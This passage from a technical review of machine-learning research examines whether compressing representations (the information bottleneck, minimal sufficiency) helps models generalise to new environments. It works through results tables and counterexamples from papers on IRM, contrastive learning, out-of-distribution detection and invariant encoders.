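The practical objective adds a multiple of the variance of the network's output to the IRMv1 loss. Variance is easier to calculate than entropy and sets an upper limit on it, because the normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. For the coloured digits, the team applied the penalty to the layer before the output, where it worked much better than on the output itself. A network can in principle reduce the variance of that layer without discarding information, by shrinking the layer's values and enlarging the weights applied to them.

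Ahuja and colleagues also prove that the penalty speeds up learning in the two-bit example. Without it, gradient descent eventually reduces the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight to zero, but very slowly. With p = 0.9 and one choice of penalty, the ratio falls to 0.001 in a time that would leave it at 0.09 or higher without the penalty.

The first experiments used linear models on small artificial problems. The regression row shows squared error, and the other rows show the fraction of wrong answers. The oracle is a model trained on data without spurious correlations.

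| Problem | Training environments | Ordinary training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, partly informative | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Cows and camels, fully informative | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cows and camels, fully informative | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Classification, partly informative | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
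| Classification, partly informative | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

In the second problem, the background matches the animal at least 95 percent of the time in the three basic environments, and its features are 100 times as large as the animal's. Compression nearly eliminates the errors, as the theory predicts. But IB-IRM loses this advantage with six environments, even though its guarantee covers the problem. The guarantee applies to the best solution, which training with a particular choice of penalties may not find.

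The image experiments measured accuracy in percent:

| Images | Ordinary training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, ten colours | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Original coloured digits, tuned on the test environment | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Original coloured digits, tuned on the training environments | 17.2 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
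| COCO objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

Comparing IB-ERM with ordinary training isolates the effect of compression. On the ten digits, compression adds 11.5 points, less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and the oracle's 99.0 percent. On the original coloured digits, IB-ERM scores 50.2 percent, no better than guessing between two equally common labels. The Terra Incognita result comes from one test location and three runs, and ordinary training varied by several points between runs.

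### The Invariant Information Bottleneck

The other group tested invariance differently. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, maximise

I(Z;Y) − λ · I(Y;E | Z) − β · I(X;Z),

where E is the environment. The middle term is zero exactly when Y ⊥ E | Z, the definition of invariance used here. To estimate it, they train two classifiers, one that sees only Z and one that also sees the environment. If the second has a lower loss, the environment still provides information about the label. For the last term, the encoder adds noise to its output, and a penalty pulls the output's distribution towards a standard normal one.

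The exact middle term is stricter than IRMv1's slope penalty and would penalise the zero-slope predictor that Kamath and colleagues found. But the term equals only about 0.001 bits in that example, so it would make a difference only with a large λ and a very accurate estimate.

Li and colleagues add compression because a few training environments may not expose every spurious feature. Some combinations of spurious features look stable by coincidence, but including them takes more bits, so choosing the smallest representation that passes the invariance test should remove them. This works if the invariant features predict better than any others of the same size, but they might not. In the earlier example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the sum of two environmental features looks stable in training and alone misclassifies under 2 percent of training cases. An invariant feature with mean 1 and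 variance 1 misclassifies 16 percent, so an encoder with room for one number would do better in training by keeping the sum.

On the ten coloured digits, Li and colleagues report 74.2 percent for their method, 71.8 for IB-IRM and 11.2 for ordinary training. Ahuja and colleagues found a much higher figure for ordinary training, 60.3 percent. Li and colleagues' method scored 69.52 percent without the invariance term and 66.93 without compression. But the same two scores, with the same error margins, appear for a different experiment, which uses CIFAR-10 photographs marked with coloured lines. At least one pair is probably a copying error, so we can't tell from these results how much compression contributes.

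They also used DomainBed, a collection of standard tests in which a model is trained on several environments and tested on another. Averaged over seven datasets, their method scored 64.9 percent, compared with 63.2 for ordinary training. Most of the difference comes from three datasets, with gains of 4.4 points on Terra Incognita, 3.2 on the original coloured digits and 2.9 on OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects. On the coloured digits, all fourteen methods scored below the 50 percent that guessing would give.

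### Starting from a causal graph

In *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, Javidian (2026) trains an encoder that compresses only the target's *Markov blanket*, which consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, the target is independent of all the remaining variables. The method requires the blanket, and the encoder learns from a single environment.

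This restriction ensures sufficiency but not invariance. The blanket includes effects of the target, and a change in how the target produces them can make predictions unreliable. Javidian therefore assumes that the distribution of the target given its blanket is the same in the new environment.

In the motivating example, the target depends only on a few stable causes and noise. Many other variables are proxies for the same causes, and their relation to the causes changes sign in the new environment. In that environment, a linear bottleneck on the blanket had an R² of 0.82, while one on all the variables had an R² of −15.89, much worse than always predicting the mean.

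Javidian attributes the second result to the bottleneck's tendency to rely on the proxies, but also proves that, in linear models with normal noise, restricting the encoder to the blanket loses nothing, because the best predictor from all the variables gives the proxies no weight. If the training distribution were known exactly, the two bottlenecks would make the same predictions. The failure therefore probably comes from errors in estimating the weights from a finite sample.

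Compression also contributes little to the linear method's success. When the target is a single number, the best linear encoder is one weighted sum of the inputs, with weights proportional to those of ordinary least-squares regression, so the method reduces to linear regression on the blanket.

The linear method still does well compared with a plain neural network. On a simulated genetic model with 64 variables, its R² was 0.567, while the network's was −1.771. Javidian also used measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells, training on cells with one stimulus and predicting each of ten proteins in cells with another. The linear method did better than the network on nine of the ten. On five, however, it had the same R² as a Bayesian network, which models the causal graph without a bottleneck. A nonlinear version does compress its input, but it also sees different inputs from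 the plain network, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of compression.

### Text as an anchor

Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, use language to decide what information an image encoder should keep. They start with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. For each class, they use CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" as a fixed anchor.

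The loss has three parts. The first pulls each image towards the anchor of its class and away from the others. The second draws images of the same class together by rewarding a long average vector. The third turns that average towards the anchor. The last two come from approximating I(Z;X | Y), the information about the image that the representation keeps beyond the label.

With a ResNet-50 image network, the method's accuracy averaged 75.4 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 68.3 for the best earlier methods. A classifier trained on the network's frozen features scored 64.0. Lyou and colleagues do not compare the method with ordinary training of the whole network, so the closest baseline is their own method with only the first part of the loss. The table gives its accuracy on OfficeHome, on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and on DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

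| Loss | OfficeHome | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | 73.4 | 92.6 | 35.5 |
| Anchors and alignment | 76.0 | 94.2 | 37.3 |
| Anchors and compression | 78.9 | 95.8 | 57.6 |
| All three | 79.0 | 96.9 | 58.3 |

Here, adding compression raised accuracy by 3 to 22 points over the anchors alone. The meaning of the anchors matters less when there are few classes. With random vectors as anchors, accuracy fell only from 79.0 to 76.6 percent on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, but from 58.3 to 36.4 percent on DomainNet, which has more.

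The compression term does not compare environments, so it cannot directly detect that a feature is unstable. In the original coloured digits, colour has 0.61 bits of entropy given the label, and shape has 0.81. Penalising I(Z;X | Y) would therefore favour colour, as would the reward for prediction. The method is better suited to photographs where the object determines the label. Its advantage was largest on NICO++, a benchmark where backgrounds change. It scored 95.7 percent there with ResNet-50, compared with 82.6 percent for the best alternative.

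### Controlling the volume of each class

*Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* (ICML 2026) represents each class in each environment as a low-dimensional plane in the network's feature space. One part of the loss rotates each class's planes so that they align across environments. The other controls the planes' volume so that alignment doesn't flatten them and erase differences between classes.

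This method controls complexity, but not always by compressing. According to the Chinese science news report *新算法实现AI精准跨域判别* (Gan, 2026), the model uses more dimensions when there are few classes and fewer when there are many. Gan writes that its average accuracy on DomainBed is significantly higher than that of mainstream invariance methods. The paper's abstract describes it only as competitive with strong baselines and gives no margin over ordinary training. It also states that ablations show both parts are necessary, which would support controlling complexity but not making representations as small as possible.

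Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) show how a related objective can fail in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*. *Maximal coding rate reduction* spreads out the representations of all the data while keeping those within each class compact. It measures spread by the number of bits needed to store the vectors to a given precision.

Their model also has two bits. A stable bit always equals the label, and an unstable one differs from it with probability δ. An encoder that uses only the unstable bit falls short of the best possible value of the objective by

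½ log(1 + δ(1 − δ) · a²/(1 + a)),

where a is larger for finer precision. With a = 4 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is about 5 percent of the best value. If the relation reverses in a new environment, so that δ = 0.99, the encoder leads to 99 percent errors. The stable bit is fully informative here and gives a strictly better objective, but an encoder can come very close to the optimum without using it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the same coding operation has to be optimal in every training environment.

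They also trained a ResNet-18 this way on Waterbirds, where 95 percent of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. With the backgrounds reversed, it recognised 57.1 percent of the landbirds but only 10.9 percent of the waterbirds.

### What the benchmarks can show

If most hand-labelled datasets have fully informative invariant features, they are poor tests of an invariance penalty. In the classification theorems, adding IRM's constraint never creates a guarantee for such data. Ordinary training already has a guarantee when the test images contain only combinations of features seen in training. When they contain new values of the spurious features, the guarantee comes from compression. Real networks are not linear and do not reach exact optima, so an invariance penalty may still help in practice. But a higher score on such a benchmark would not show that the penalty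 helped for the reason given in the theory.

The original coloured digits are a better test in principle, because invariance and training accuracy conflict. But this conflict also means we can't use training accuracy to choose the strength of the penalties, because a search for the best training score selects a network that uses colour. This explains why the methods of Ahuja and colleagues that scored 67 or 68 percent after tuning on the test environment scored below 20 percent otherwise. The ten-digit version has no such conflict, and both ways of tuning gave nearly the same results.

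Training environments may also be too similar for any method to learn from their differences. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples stayed low even with more data when the environments did not differ in informative ways. We can therefore learn little about a method from its failure on such a benchmark.

Pretraining creates the opposite problem, because many recent methods start from networks trained on huge image collections that may include pictures like those in the supposedly unseen environment. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that this leakage obscures how much methods generalise. As a partial check, they used DINOv2, a network trained without labels and therefore less likely to have this advantage. Their method still clearly beat a classifier on the frozen features, while most other methods scored about the same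 as that classifier.

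## What a minimal representation throws away, from 2022

A representation that is minimal for one target can be useless for another. In the evenly pooled X-rays, the partition {a,b},{c,d} is minimal sufficient for pneumonia. If a hospital later wants to find every scan with the metal mark, this partition doesn't help, even though the mark is clearly visible in the image.

A minimal sufficient representation carries no more information about any other variable than any other sufficient representation does. This helps if the variable is a nuisance, but hurts if a later task has to predict it.

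### Two views in place of a target

Many encoders learn before anyone has chosen a target. In *contrastive learning*, a program makes two altered copies of each image, called *views*, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The encoder learns to give similar outputs for views of the same image and dissimilar outputs for views of different images. For the first view, v₁, the second view, v₂, serves as the target, so a sufficient representation of v₁ keeps all the information v₁ contains about v₂.

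Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, asked what this does to later tasks. A video and its soundtrack, for instance, share enough information to identify a person but not to track a moving object. For a later target T, their theorem states that

I(v₁;T) = I(Z_min;T) + I(v₁;T | v₂) ≥ I(Z_suf;T) ≥ I(Z_min;T),

where Z_min is the minimal sufficient representation and Z_suf any other sufficient one. The term I(v₁;T | v₂) is what the first view adds about T once we know the second.

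Suppose flowers come in two shapes and two colours, all four combinations are equally common, and the second view has a random colour. The views share only the shape, so Z_min keeps only the shape. If T is the flower's colour, v₁ carries 1 bit about T and Z_min carries none, so the loss is 1 bit, which matches the formula.

The inequalities hold in general, because Z_min is a function of Z_suf and Z_suf comes from v₁. The equation needs two more assumptions. One is that Z_min contains only information that v₂ also has, which Wang and colleagues describe as usual. For an encoder without noise, this makes Z_min a natural latent of the two views, and exact natural latents are rare. In the example of the two sensors that report the same hidden bit with 1 percent errors, the minimal representation of the first report is that report itself. If T is also the first report, nothing is lost, but the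 equation gives a loss of 0.14 bits.

The other assumption is that v₂ adds nothing about T once we know v₁. The proofs in the paper's appendix assume only that the representation depends on other variables through v₁, and that is not enough. For example, if the views are independent fair bits and T records whether they differ, the formula gives a loss of 1 bit, although v₁ alone contains no information about T. The loss is always I(v₁;T | Z_min), but this expression is less convenient because it depends on the encoder.

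### Rewarding extra information

Because the downstream task T is unknown during training, Wang and colleagues train the encoder to keep more information about each view in general. They add a multiple of I(Z;v) to the contrastive objective for each view, whereas the information bottleneck would subtract it. One version trains a decoder to reconstruct the view from the representation. Another adds noise to the representations and pushes them apart.

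The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that they reported in 2022 for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, with and without the redrawing term. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its output.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 network | With redrawing | ImageNet network | With redrawing |
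|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 85.8 | 85.8 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Textures | 29.5 | 33.7 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Birds | 8.9 | 10.9 | 36.5 | 37.4 |
| Flowers | 42.8 | 54.2 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Traffic signs | 92.4 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 96.5 |

The term made almost no difference on the original collection and helped on the others, as the theory suggests. With the smaller network, accuracy rose most on flowers, perhaps because the training views had random colour changes and colour helps to tell flowers apart. With the larger network, the gains on the other collections were only about one point. Too large a reward lowered accuracy again, since much of what an encoder can keep is noise.

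These experiments don't show directly that the encoders were minimal. Wang and colleagues did not measure I(Z;v), and a linear classifier might do better because the same information has become easier to read. They also tried two penalties that remove unshared information. Accuracy barely changed, and they concluded that little such information was left to remove. But they had chosen each penalty's strength by accuracy on the original collection, which could have favoured a penalty too weak to have much effect.

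Discarding information is easier to defend if we know which later tasks to expect. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, assume that the alterations used to make views never change a label. Images that the alterations can connect form groups, and every later task gives all the images in a group the same label. An encoder needs to keep only which group an image belongs to, which is called a maximal invariant.

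Some encoders would let a linear classifier perfectly solve every task in which all images in a group share a label. Among these, the ones with the lowest worst-case error after training on a limited number of labels are exactly those that give all images in a group the same output. For K equally common groups and n labelled examples, that error is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, the probability that a new image belongs to a group with no labelled example. With 1,000 labels, it is 37 percent for 1,000 groups and 0.004 percent for 100. Discarding more detail therefore reduces the number of labels needed, as long as the discarded details never affect a label. Grouping images that differ by random colour changes breaks that condition if two species of flower differ only in colour.

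### Sleepers as environments

In work on domain generalisation, where "domain" means what we have called an environment, minimality is meant to remove traces of the environment. *MEASURE* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to sleep staging, which means labelling stretches of a brain-wave recording as waking, dreaming (REM) sleep or one of three other stages. Each sleeper is an environment. The paper's theorem states that a minimal sufficient representation carries no more information about the environment E than any other sufficient one.

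The proof starts from the identity

I(Z;E) = I(v₂;E) + I(Z;E | v₂) − I(v₂;E | Z).

This needs no assumptions, because it only splits I(Z,v₂;E) in two ways. The next step, that I(v₂;E | Z_suf) ≤ I(v₂;E | Z_min), does not follow from the data-processing inequality, which the proof cites for it. Suppose the views are again independent fair bits, and E records whether they differ. Then v₁ itself is a sufficient representation, and a constant is a minimal one. The left side is 1 bit, because the two views together reveal E, and the right side is 0. The proof also sets I(Z_min;E | v₂) to zero, which again relies on the natural-latent assumption.

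The theorem is still true, simply because Z_min is a function of Z_suf.

Even a minimal sufficient representation can keep a lot of information. If both views come from the same person's recording, it has to keep any trait that survives the alterations, because the views share it. Jo and colleagues therefore also pair recordings of the same sleep stage from different people. But even a perfect record of the stages contains information about the sleeper, since deep sleep declines with age and is reduced in insomnia. Forcing I(Z;E) to zero would then remove information about the target. Invariance in our sense, Y ⊥ E | Z, does not require I(Z;E) = 0.

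The training method does more than the theorem covers. It starts with a contrastive loss that uses the stage labels, then adds a reward for spreading out each person's recordings in the representation. The reward uses labels for the sleepers, much as the bottleneck methods from 2021 onwards use environment labels, so the experiments do not test compression alone. Jo and colleagues apply the loss to several layers of the network, because they worry that applying it only to the last layer would remove useful detail. They tested each method on people absent from its training data, with these accuracies in percent:

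| Method | SleepEDF-20 (20 people) | MASS (62 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with the same network design | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| New reward, last layer only | 85.9 | 87.9 |
| Several layers, without the reward | 85.9 | 88.0 |
| Several layers, with the reward | 87.3 | 88.3 |

The reward did not improve on the earlier method when applied to the last layer alone. Jo and colleagues suggest that minimality by itself may make the lower layers less informative, which is close to Wang and colleagues' objection. The full method gained 1.1 points on one dataset and 0.3 on the other.

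### Separating content from style without labels

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, train an encoder without labels for either the objects or the environments. They split its output into a part s for meaning, such as "dog", and a part v for variation, such as the style of a drawing. If M is the meaning, they want s to be sufficient for what the views share about M while I(s;x | M), the rest of its information about the image x, is as small as possible. They rewrite this quantity as

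I(s;x | M) = I(s;v) + I(s,v;x | M) − I(v;x | M),

and so train s and v to share little information, while v keeps as much as possible about the image beyond its meaning. A decoder enforces the second goal by redrawing one view from its own v and the other view's s.

The network still depends on the alterations to determine what counts as meaning. A program makes them by mixing the frequency strengths of one image with those of another, which mostly changes style. The method and the theorem on groups of images therefore depend on the same judgement about which alterations are harmless.

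Pan and colleagues also give an upper bound on the lowest achievable error on later tasks, but it is too loose to be informative. The bound is 1 − exp(−(H(T) + I(Z;x | M))), with entropy in nats. Minimality lowers it by reducing I(Z;x | M), but even when that term is zero, the bound for K equally common classes is 1 − 1/K, the error rate of random guessing.

The experiments are more informative. Pan and colleagues trained on three of the four picture styles in PACS, with labels for a fraction of the training images, and tested on the fourth. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

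| Loss | 1% labelled | 5% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 42.5 | 56.2 | 64.8 |
| With separation of s and v | 42.9 | 57.9 | 65.3 |
| With redrawing | 44.8 | 57.7 | 67.4 |
| With both | 45.3 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

The full method beat SimCLR V2 by 26.7 points with 10 percent of the labels. The contrastive-only version beat it by 23.2 points, so most of the advantage came from other choices, such as the network and the alterations. Redrawing alone also helped more than separation alone in two of the three columns. Redrawing trains the encoder to keep more of the image, so not all of these gains support discarding information.

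### Recognising a foreign image

A classifier for slides of colon tissue should detect when it is given a chest X-ray. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that training on a single kind of image removes the information needed to do this.

They divide the input into class features x_y, which determine the label in training, and domain features x_d, which are independent of x_y. Their theorem is that a sufficient representation Z that minimises the bottleneck loss satisfies I(x_d;Z) = 0, so Z contains no information about the domain features. This follows from Achille and Soatto's nuisance bound, which is zero when the input determines the label.

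The theorem concerns the training distribution, where foreign images have probability zero. An encoder could output the correct label for every colon slide and a special value, "foreign", for everything else. It would be minimal sufficient in training and would detect every chest X-ray. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, contrary to what Yang and colleagues claim. It can happen because the training objective on one domain does not depend on how the encoder handles images from another.

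Trained networks often do perform poorly in practice. Yang and colleagues used eleven single-domain datasets, including satellite photographs, food and playing cards. They measured the percentage of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. "New classes" are classes from the same dataset that the team left out of training. The table shows the average percentage over ten of the datasets, and lower is better.

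| Detector | New classes | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on the dataset, using its confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| The same network, using distances between features | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 trained further on the dataset, using distances | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| DINOv2 without further training, using distances | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 filter, then ResNet-50 distances | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The two DINOv2 rows are the best evidence for the argument. Before further training, the network almost always separated foreign images from familiar ones. Further training on one dataset raised its false-alarm rate for foreign images from 0.9 to 25.4 percent.

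But some domain information survives. For colon tissue, a ResNet-50's confidence gave a false-alarm rate of 53.0 percent on foreign images, while distances between the same network's features gave 13.2. The first detector had failed to use information that the network still contained. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure I(x_d;Z) and that poor detection does not prove it is small. (Their abstract gives the 53 percent as the figure for handwritten digits, but it is the average over eight foreign collections. The figure for digits is 38.2.)

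Their solution, in the last row, uses two networks. An unmodified DINOv2 acts as a *domain filter*, rejecting a new image if its 50th-nearest neighbour among the training images is further away than it is for 99 percent of the training images themselves. The specialised network handles the rest. The filter works poorly if the training images include unrepresentative pictures. In the dataset of rocks, which the table leaves out, pictures such as one of a marble countertop made the threshold so loose that the false-alarm rate only fell from 61.8 to 52.5 percent.

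### Keeping redundant features

In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) make a more general case for keeping features that training does not need. They treat a representation as a set of features for a linear classifier. Two representations carry *equivalent information* if the classifier can reach the same lowest loss with either one as with both combined. They prove that any two representations that minimise the expected training loss are equivalent in this sense.

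This resembles the uniqueness theorem for minimal sufficient representations, though equivalent representations need not be recodings of each other. Both results depend on the distribution. Suppose shape and colour each match the label perfectly in training. Then either one alone is minimal sufficient, because each determines the other. In a new environment where shape and colour no longer match, an encoder that keeps only one of them may work while an encoder that keeps only the other fails.

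A representation that keeps both shape and colour would also be minimal sufficient here, because the second feature adds no entropy to the first. Minimality therefore allows redundancy when it is exact. If colour matched the label only 95 percent of the time, keeping it as well as shape would add 0.29 bits, and a strict compression penalty would remove colour.

Ordinary training seems to remove such features even without an explicit bottleneck. Zhang and Bottou argue that training does little to preserve a feature that adds nothing to those already in the network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. The penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4 to 94.9 percent. But when they froze the network and trained a linear classifier for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered accuracy from 49.7 to 29.2 percent.

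The paper proposes training the same network several times from different random starting points and joining the outputs. The table shows percent accuracy for networks trained on ImageNet, with a new linear classifier for each of the other datasets.

| Networks | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One much wider ResNet-50 | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
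| Four, trained together as one | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four, trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten, trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

The ten separate networks did no better on ImageNet than the wide one, but they did 11 points better on iNaturalist. The four networks trained together did worse than the four trained separately, even though they had the same design, so size alone does not explain the gain. In another experiment, joining five snapshots from a single training run worked about as well as joining five separate networks, so a network seems to learn useful features during training and then lose them.

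The same approach helped with tumour detection across hospitals. Zhang and Bottou trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from another. Models that started from one ordinary network averaged 66.6 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Models that started from twenty joined networks averaged 76.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Adding an invariance penalty to the joined networks gave 76.4 percent. Bonsai, an earlier method designed to find different features by reweighting the training data, did slightly better, at 78.2 percent without the penalty.

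### What would decide between the two

Whether to discard a feature depends on what we know about the coming shift and whether we will have labels after it. In the original coloured digits, where colour matches the label only 10 percent of the time at test, the best possible classifiers would have these test accuracies:

| Encoder keeps | Classifier trained on the old environments | Classifier retrained with labels from the new one |
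|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Shape and colour | 10% | 90% |

With new labels, a classifier can learn that the correlation between colour and label has reversed, which makes colour the better feature. An encoder that had discarded colour would lower accuracy by 15 points. Without new labels, the classifier keeps using colour as it did before, and discarding colour raises accuracy by 65 points. But compression alone would keep colour, so we need environment labels or knowledge of the problem to identify it as the feature to discard.

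Most of Zhang and Bottou's evidence belongs in the right-hand column, because they train a new classifier with labels from each new collection. The hospital experiment is an exception, because they had no labels from the test hospital for training. Much of the benefit there may come from reducing the role of chance, since a single network may miss the features that work at the test hospital, while twenty together are likely to include some that do.

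If we know neither what the shift will be nor whether labels will arrive, storing the larger representation has a practical advantage, because we can compute a smaller one from it later but can't recover a discarded feature without the original inputs. However, a classifier trained later on the larger representation can go wrong in more ways and may need more labels to avoid them.

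## When a minimal robust encoder must be invariant, a result of 2026

In April 2026, Slavutsky and Blei asked which encoder does best on average in unseen environments. They proved that, under conditions that rarely hold exactly, the most compressed of the best encoders is also invariant. They also argued that when environments affect the target directly, modelling their differences works better than searching for an encoder that removes them.

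### Splitting the risk in a new environment

Suppose each new hospital is a random draw from a population of hospitals, with distribution p(e). A model has to forecast the diagnosis from the image alone, with probabilities q(y|x). Its *environment-average risk* is

R̄ = E[ D( p(y|x,e) ‖ q(y|x) ) ],

averaged over hospitals and their images. This is the model's extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the correct probabilities at every hospital.

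Adding and subtracting log p(y|x) inside the average splits the risk in two:

R̄ = I(Y;E | X) + R, where R = E[ D( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x) ) ].

The term I(Y;E | X) is the information that the hospital's identity would add to the image. It is irreducible, because no model that sees only the image can lower it. The other term, R, is the *marginal risk*, which compares the model with the best possible forecast from the image. If the model predicts from a representation Z = f(X), the marginal risk splits again:

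R = I(X;Y | Z) + E[ D( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) ].

Here I(X;Y | Z) is the information about Y that the encoder has lost, and the last term is the loss from a predictor that uses Z poorly.

Slavutsky and Blei call a representation *robust* if some predictor in the chosen family can use it to reach the lowest average risk across environments that the family of encoders and predictors allows. It is *ε-robust* if some predictor in the family can use it to come within ε of that minimum.

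If the lowest marginal risk is zero, a robust representation Z has I(X;Y | Z) = 0, which means Z is sufficient for Y under the pooled distribution that weights each environment by p(e). Ordinary training on pooled data therefore has the same target, and it would reach the same minimum with flexible networks and data from enough environments. A specialised method can help only because real training sets contain few environments and limited data.

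### The proposition and its proof

Slavutsky and Blei's Proposition 8 assumes that the environment influences two kinds of hidden features, causal (c) and spurious (s). The input depends on both, but the target depends only on c. A robust representation is *minimal* if it is a function of every other robust representation in the family. The proposition states that if some model reaches zero marginal risk and some robust representation is invariant, every minimal robust representation is invariant.

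To prove this, let Z be minimal and robust, and let W be robust and invariant.

1. Both Z and W lose no predictive information, so P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X) = P(Y | W).
2. Z is minimal and W is robust, so Z is a function of W.
3. In environment e, P(Y | Z, e) is therefore an average of P(Y | W, e) over the values of W that produce this value of Z.
4. W is invariant, so P(Y | W, e) = P(Y | W), which equals P(Y | Z) by step 1.
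5. Every term in the average is the same, so P(Y | Z, e) = P(Y | Z).

Only step 2 uses minimality. Without minimality, Z could contain information that W lacks, and the relation between that information and the target could vary with the environment.

### Two coins

A small example shows that we can't drop minimality. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent fair coins, with these probabilities for the target:

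| c₁, c₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The input is x = (c₁, c₂ XOR s), so its second component equals c₂ if s = 0 and is flipped if s = 1. The probability that s = 1 is 0.1 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, and the two environments are equally likely.

In the pooled data, the second digit of the input is wrong half the time, so it gives no information about c₂. The best forecast is 0.8 if c₁ = 1 and 0.2 if c₁ = 0. An encoder that keeps only c₁ is therefore sufficient for the pool. It is also invariant, because the same two probabilities hold in each environment.

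An encoder that keeps all of x is equally robust, because a predictor can ignore the extra digit. But it is not invariant, because when x = (1, 1), the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.88 in the first environment and 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.72 in the second.

### Testing the premises

The result assumes that an invariant robust encoder exists, which is demanding. Slavutsky and Blei say that in practice this requires recovering the causal features completely from the input. When that is possible, the causal features are fully informative, and the weights of the environments don't matter.

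The two-coin example shows that complete recovery is not necessary, since nobody could recover c₂ from the pooled data. But, as with the two invented hospitals, this depends on equal weights. If the first environment has three quarters of the weight, the second digit is right 70 percent of the time, and the pooled forecasts for (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) become 0.84, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.16. A robust encoder then has to keep all four inputs apart, so no robust encoder is invariant.

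If the family contains a minimal robust encoder, the proposition implies that this encoder is invariant whenever some robust encoder is. The converse also holds, because the minimal encoder is itself robust. This makes the proposition more useful as a test than as a guarantee, since we can find out whether any robust encoder is invariant by checking only the minimal one.

For a binary target, the minimal robust representation is the pooled forecast P(Y = 1 | X), up to relabelling. It is invariant if it is *calibrated* in every environment, meaning that, for example, 80 percent of cases with a forecast of 0.8 turn out positive in each one. In the unequally weighted example, cases with a forecast of 0.84 turn out positive with frequency 0.88 in one environment and 0.72 in the other, so no robust encoder is invariant.

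Such comparisons are harder with real samples. For sets of variables, Patel guarantees correct recovery only if every set that is not invariant misses invariance by a fixed margin. The analysis also assumes that the estimation error depends on the sample size of the smallest environment and usually shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of that size.

Slavutsky and Blei's causal model also has no spurious features produced by the target, such as colour in the original coloured digits. The proof above doesn't use the causal model, so the argument remains valid with such features, but they usually make its premise false, as colour does for those digits.

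The proposition also requires the family of encoders to contain a minimal robust encoder. Suppose the input includes another fair coin, N, unrelated to everything else, and the family contains only two encoders, one that keeps c₁ and N and one that keeps c₁ and the unreliable digit. With equal weights, both are robust, and the encoder that keeps N is invariant. Neither is a function of the other, so there is no minimal robust encoder and the proposition does not apply. Trained networks have a similar problem, since they tend to give every image a slightly different output and the training objective does nothing to merge these outputs.

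Slavutsky and Blei state the proposition only for zero marginal risk, which real models never quite reach. An approximate version follows from the chain rule, however. If Z is a function of W, then

I(Y;E | Z) ≤ I(Y;W | Z) + I(Y;E | W) ≤ I(X;Y | Z) + I(Y;E | W).

The left side measures how far Z is from invariance. If W is exactly invariant, the left side is at most the predictive information that Z has lost. But a limit of 0.001 bits still allows a discrepancy of a whole bit for a value of Z that occurs once in a thousand cases.

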